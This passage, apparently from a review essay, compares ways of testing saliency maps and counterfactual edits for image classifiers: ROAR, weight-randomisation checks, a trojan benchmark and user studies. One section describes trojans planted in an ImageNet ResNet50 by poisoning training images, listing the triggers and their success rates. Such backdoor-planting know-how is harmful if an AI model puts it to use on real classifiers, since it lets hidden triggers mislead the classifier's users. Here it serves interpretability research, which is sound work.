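ECED's edits also depend on a text description of the target class, so Stable Diffusion receives the word "zebra" whether or not the classifier uses stripes. Luu and colleagues limit the text's influence by adding noise for only 5 of the 50 steps each time, but they repeat the process many times. Running ECED with the classifier's gradient switched off would show how much the text contributes. If stripes still appeared, they would be poor evidence of what the classifier uses.

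The background, which is meant to stay unchanged, also needs checking. ECED adjusts the decoder for each photograph to reproduce the background as closely as possible. On 100 photographs, the mean squared error in the background was 0.0050 before the edit and 0.0081 afterwards. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are typical errors of about 18 and 23 brightness levels out of 255. Luu and colleagues say that the background looks essentially unaltered, but adversarial examples can work with changes of a single level. Pasting the original background back and rerunning the classifier would show whether the background changes had helped to alter its answer.

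### Checking the edited image

The simplest check is to run the edited image through the original classifier. This is useful when the search used a stand-in or a robust classifier, because the original may respond differently. It adds little when the search followed the original classifier's own gradient and stopped only after the prediction had changed.

Bender and colleagues use this check on edits that a linear stand-in has selected. DiDAE now moves each feature only as far as the largest or smallest value found in real images, which avoids the extremely long moves that its earlier formula could require. If P is the stand-in's score, w its weights and v the direction of the feature, the answer can change only if the allowed move is at least

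|P / (w · v)|

With a score of 2 and a product w · v of 0.5, the move has to be at least 4. If real images allow a move of only 3, DiDAE skips the edit. Otherwise it decodes the edited image, runs the original classifier on it, and encodes it again to confirm that the intended feature moved in the right direction. An edit counts as verified only if it passes both tests.

One experiment used a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. One of the features with verified edits was automatically labelled "tracks", but images from before and after editing showed that it represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general. Fine-tuning the classifier on edits of this feature raised its average accuracy across combinations of car type and track from 96.4% to 97.2%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the edits had identified something the classifier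 used.

The verification confirms that the intended feature changed, but other features may have changed with it. An edit that lightens the hair and adds make-up could pass both tests even if the classifier responded only to the make-up. The check also misses any feature that the embedding does not represent, because the method never generates an edit for it.

Comparing several generators is a better test for features that change together. In the example with hair and make-up, a generator trained on faces in which the two vary independently would give different edits for the two classifiers. Agreement between generators is less informative if they share training data or a design limitation. Two generators trained on CelebA may both associate beards with men, and two autoencoders with short codes may both discard a faint texture.

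Cohen and colleagues also suggest using their method to compare classifiers while keeping the generator fixed. If two classifiers lead to different edits of the same X-ray, the difference comes from the classifiers, because everything else is the same. But similar edits do not show that the classifiers use the same features, as the example of the hair and make-up classifiers shows.

Comparing the score of the edited image with that of the unedited reconstruction avoids attributing the effect of lost detail to the edit. Logits are best for this comparison, since a probability close to 0 or 1 can hide a large change. The effect of reconstruction is also worth reporting. In the two-pixel example, the fall from 2 to −1 is the only sign that the classifier depends on something the autoencoder cannot reproduce. A small change in the score after reconstruction is less conclusive, because the autoencoder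 may have discarded one pattern that raised the score and another that lowered it by the same amount.

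## Whether the explanations find known causes and help people

A smooth mask, a filtered gradient and a latent edit can all look convincing, so comparing them requires a test that doesn't depend on how they look. Petsiuk and colleagues intended the deletion and insertion scores as such a test. The scores track the classifier's output as pixels are removed or added, but that output may change simply because the training data contained no photographs with missing pixels.

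Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this effect. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and the rest came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

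This explains how an adversarial artefact can get a good deletion score. The insertion score has a similar weakness, because the classifier has to classify a blurred image with a few sharp fragments. The two scores also don't always improve together, as when FORGrad's filter improved insertion but not deletion.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose an alternative called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They use a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top-ranked share with the average colour, then train and test new networks on the altered images. If the method ranked informative pixels first, the new networks should have low accuracy. Because these networks were trained on images with pixels replaced, the replacement itself should not cause errors.

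The table shows the accuracy of the new networks after the top 90% of pixels were removed. Lower accuracy means a better map. Food-101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds. Guided backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the image.

| Ranking of the pixels | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
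| Random | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Plain gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backprop | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| SquareGrad | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest has little effect, and the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backprop all do worse than a random ranking. SquareGrad and VarGrad do far better than the rest. The sign of the gradient explains part of the difference. Ranking by signed values puts pixels with strongly negative values last, so they stay in the image even though they affect the score. But when Hooker and colleagues squared the values of a single map without averaging over noisy copies, the ranking was only slightly better than random.

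They also noticed that SquareGrad and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image. This probably matters a great deal, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can learn to fill in scattered gaps but not a missing bird. ROAR may therefore give better scores to maps with large coherent patches, even when a speckled map describes the classifier just as well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports evidence of this on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues slightly outperformed the paper's own method, InputIBA, but smoothing InputIBA's maps brought it to about the same level.

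A more basic limitation is that ROAR tests new networks instead of the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR's result is more informative about the key features of the dataset than about a particular classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

Their own artificial example shows how the two can come apart. Each data point has 16 inputs,

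x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the class depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only four inputs contain information about the class. The noise η affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues ranked the 12 uninformative inputs first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these inputs, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they began to remove the informative ones.

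They took this as a success for ROAR, which it is if the aim is to find inputs that predict the class. But the original classifier was a least-squares fit, which can use the 12 uninformative inputs to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. Deleting the 12 harms this classifier because it depends on them, whereas a retrained classifier can do the subtraction with the four remaining inputs. A map that highlighted the 12 might therefore describe the classifier fairly, even though it would be a poor guide to the data.

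ROAR also rates an adversarial pattern as unimportant if it affects only one network, as in Nakkiran's examples, because new networks trained without the pattern are no less accurate. This stops a map from scoring well by highlighting such patterns, but it also penalises a map that correctly reports their effect on the original network.

ROAR also has practical drawbacks. If two regions contain the same evidence, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, so Hooker and colleagues tested several levels of removal. They needed 540 modified datasets to test 18 methods on three collections of photographs, and trained five networks on each dataset. The 2021 paper on InputIBA restricted the test to CIFAR-10 because of the computation required.

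### Randomising the classifier

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested only whether a map depends on what the classifier has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another version, they randomised each layer separately and left the others as trained. A map that stays the same after all the weights are randomised cannot explain what the network learned.

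They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backprop failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. On every network and dataset in the study, their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised.

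The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution changed little. But the signs changed, so the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. In an image of a handwritten digit whose background pixels are 0, the product is 0 everywhere outside the strokes, so even a random gradient produces a map in the shape of the digit.

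Untrained convolutional layers can also produce outlines. In a flat part of the image, a filter gives the same response at every position, so the same ReLUs are active and the gradient is uniform. At an edge, a different set of ReLUs is active, and the gradient changes. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a single random filter. They also found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier.

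Later papers showed that the test can be easy to pass. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed the test with full randomisation on a simple network. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backprop and the plain gradient both passed a modified version of the test, and guided backprop highlighted the relevant object. Guided backprop may therefore have failed in 2018 partly because the one prominent object in each photograph was also the one that mattered.

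Researchers still use the test, and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising the weights greatly changed its maps, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The change shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A pattern of random dots computed from the weights would also pass the test, as would an adversarial artefact.

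A map that fails the test may still be useful. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map unaffected by training might give information about the architecture. For example, a map that showed the checkerboard from max-pooling would reflect a real property of the network, though not a learned one.

### Planting the cause

None of these tests starts from a known reason for the classifier's answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created known reasons in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger. They trained a ResNet50 for two more passes through ImageNet with a small share of the images altered or mislabelled, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

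The 12 triggers were of three types. A patch is a small picture pasted at a random position. A style trigger redraws the whole photograph with the textures of another image. A natural trigger is an object that already appears in the photograph, so planting it required only changing the label. The last column shows how often the trigger produced the planted answer.

| Type | Trigger | Images affected | Planted answer | Success |
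|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Any | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Style | Wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
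| Natural | Fork | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural | Apple | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Natural | Sandwich | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural | Donut | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Casper and colleagues varied the patches' colours, added noise and blurred their edges so that the network would not simply learn to respond to a sharp border.

### Saliency maps and the patches

Casper and colleagues gave the 16 attribution methods an easy version of the task, testing whether their maps highlighted a patch already present in each of 100 photographs. They computed the correlation between each map and a mask with 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, for both the ResNet50 and a VGG19 with the same patches planted. Ten of the methods used gradients, among them the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backprop. The other six changed parts of the image and observed the output.

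Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did modestly better on average. Only occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's method of sliding a grey square across the image, beat it consistently. The task suits occlusion because the cause is a single compact object that a square can cover. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to do badly with small features, large features and combinations of features.

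A map can show where the patch is and still have a low correlation with the mask. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8% of an image of 224 by 224. A map that highlighted only a quarter of the patch would show anyone where it was, yet its correlation with the mask would be only 0.48. If a map were positive at half of the pixels in the patch, equally negative at the other half and 0 elsewhere, the correlation would be 0. Methods with signed, speckled maps, such as Integrated Gradients, may therefore find the patch more often than their correlations suggest, although a person could not see it in their maps without further processing.

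The benchmark's 16 methods also did not include optimised smooth masks, wavelet masks or filtered gradients, which are all remedies for adversarial artefacts. Every trigger was easy for people to recognise, so the results don't show whether any method would reveal a faint texture.

### Reconstructing the triggers

Casper and colleagues were more interested in methods that need no photographs containing the trigger. These methods, which they call feature synthesis, generate images that make the network give a certain answer, and a person then looks for the trigger in them. They tested seven existing methods:

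- TABOR searches for a small pattern that produces the planted answer wherever it is pasted.
- Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates one neuron. There were four versions, which used either the output neuron for the planted class or neurons inside the network, and built the image either from waves or with a small drawing network.
- An adversarial patch is a pasted square whose pixels the computer optimises directly, with a total-variation penalty.
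- A robust feature-level adversary is also a pasted square, but the computer optimises the latents of an image generator instead of the pixels.

They added two methods of their own. One retrains the generator to produce many such squares. The other, SNAFUE, starts with synthetic squares and searches 265,457 pieces of real images for those that cause similar activations in the network. It then tests the 300 closest matches and keeps the ten that work best.

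For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the images from all nine methods, for a total of 1,000 participants. Guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
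| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, drawing network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, drawing network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversary, changed latents | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
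| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The adversarial patch and the feature-level adversary with changed latents both search for a square that makes the network give the planted answer, but the first changes pixels under a smoothness penalty and the second changes a generator's latents. They revealed planted patches about equally well. For natural objects, the latent search led to 80% correct answers, compared with 25% for the pixel search. This is good evidence that editing a generator's latents can help people recognise what a classifier responds to, at least when the cause is an object the generator can produce.

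No method worked well on the style triggers, although these changed the network's answers much more reliably than the natural triggers did. Results also varied greatly within each type. The feature-level adversary with changed latents helped 98% of people identify the fork, compared with only 1% for the version with a retrained generator. Such differences are hard to predict, so Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together, though the combined survey's lead over the best single method was not statistically significant.

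Synthetic images can also contain artefacts. Even if a synthetic square looks like a fork, the network may be responding to a hidden pattern in it. SNAFUE addresses this by using pieces of real images. For example, it found that pasting a cat into a picture of a photocopier could make a network classify the picture as "printer".

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods "do more with less" than attribution methods, because synthesis methods get no images with the trigger. However, they scored the maps by correlation and the synthetic images by people's answers, and people might have recognised the patches in maps with low correlations. They also acknowledge that twelve triggers and one set of multiple-choice questions are a small sample, and that real faults may be harder to find because planted rules tend to be stronger than the associations a network learns by itself.

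### What saliency maps have taught anyone

The benchmark is part of a broader complaint by Casper and colleagues that interpretability tools have rarely uncovered faults nobody knew about. A saliency map can only show what mattered in an image the user already has. Users can't learn from a map that forks make the network answer "cicada" unless they have a photograph with a fork in it, and then the wrong answer may be just as informative as the map. Casper and colleagues grant an exception for text, where attribution methods have helped to find faults in language models by guiding searches for small changes to a passage that would fool the model.

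The complaint is about discovering faults, but a map can also be useful if it only helps find the cause of a fault that is already known. Someone who knows that a classifier labels a photograph of a fork "cicada" still has to work out whether the fork, the plate or the tablecloth is responsible. The benchmark tested this task too, using patches, and most maps did poorly.

### Whether people understand the classifier better

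Studies with people often ask whether an explanation seems clear or trustworthy. Bhusal and colleagues, for example, had students rate maps from smoothed networks. Such ratings don't show whether the students understood the classifier. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) instead asked questions with known answers.

Sixt and colleagues generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks and distinguished by the position of their legs. When the leg position was ambiguous, colour helped to predict the animal. Block shape also varied with leg position, but gave no further help in the ambiguous cases. The background and posture were unrelated to the class. Because they controlled the generator, Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the classifier.

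Each participant saw one of three explanations. The first was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's score, with no further explanation. The second was a set of counterfactual images from an invertible network, which changed step by step as the score rose or fell. The third showed concepts, which were groups of pictures with highlighted regions that activated the network in similar ways. Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues analysed the answers of 192 of the 240 people who completed the study, after excluding those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers.

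| Attribute | Sorted pictures | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The counterfactual images were not significantly better overall than the sorted pictures. They helped people identify the legs and the colour, but made them more likely to think the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues did not preregister these comparisons of single attributes, which therefore deserve less weight than the overall result.

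The mistake about the background came from the edits. A separate network measured how much each attribute changed along the counterfactual series, on a scale from 0 to 1. The legs changed by 0.662 and the background by only 0.045, but 21 participants noticed the background change and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. This is evidence that features that change together mislead people.

However, the correct answer is less clear than the scoring suggests. Changing the background moved the classifier's logit by a median of 0.523, almost as much as changing the block shape (0.577). Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. Participants who called it relevant were right that it could affect the classifier's answer, though wrong about what the classifier had learned to associate with each animal. The size of a visible change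 is a poor guide to its importance, since block shape changed more in the edits than colour did (0.624 compared with 0.440) although the classifier relied more on colour.

People who saw the concepts did worse than guessing. Several complained that when an animal was highlighted, they couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or rotation mattered. A saliency map would be ambiguous in the same way, since all these attributes occupy the same pixels. But Sixt and colleagues did not include saliency maps, so this is only indirect evidence against such maps.

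### Comparisons still to be made

Neither study tested whether saliency maps help people find known causes. Casper and colleagues tested the maps on known causes but did not show them to people. Sixt and colleagues showed people counterfactual images, with no saliency maps for comparison. Cohen and colleagues showed radiologists both gradient maps and latent edits, but nobody knew what the classifiers were using, and the study measured confidence rather than understanding.

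None of the three studies compared optimised smooth masks, filtered gradients and latent edits on one classifier with a known cause. They also did not compare edits from an autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model, which would show how often people attribute to the classifier a pattern that comes from the generator. None planted a cause too faint to see, the case that matters most for adversarial artefacts.

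Pictures like those of Peeky and Stretchy would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train one classifier to rely on colour and another to rely on a faint background texture. They could then give each participant either one kind of explanation or only the sorted pictures, and ask what the classifier would answer if the colour or the background changed. Participants who took a highlighted animal as proof that the second classifier used the animal would make wrong predictions, even if the map seemed clear.
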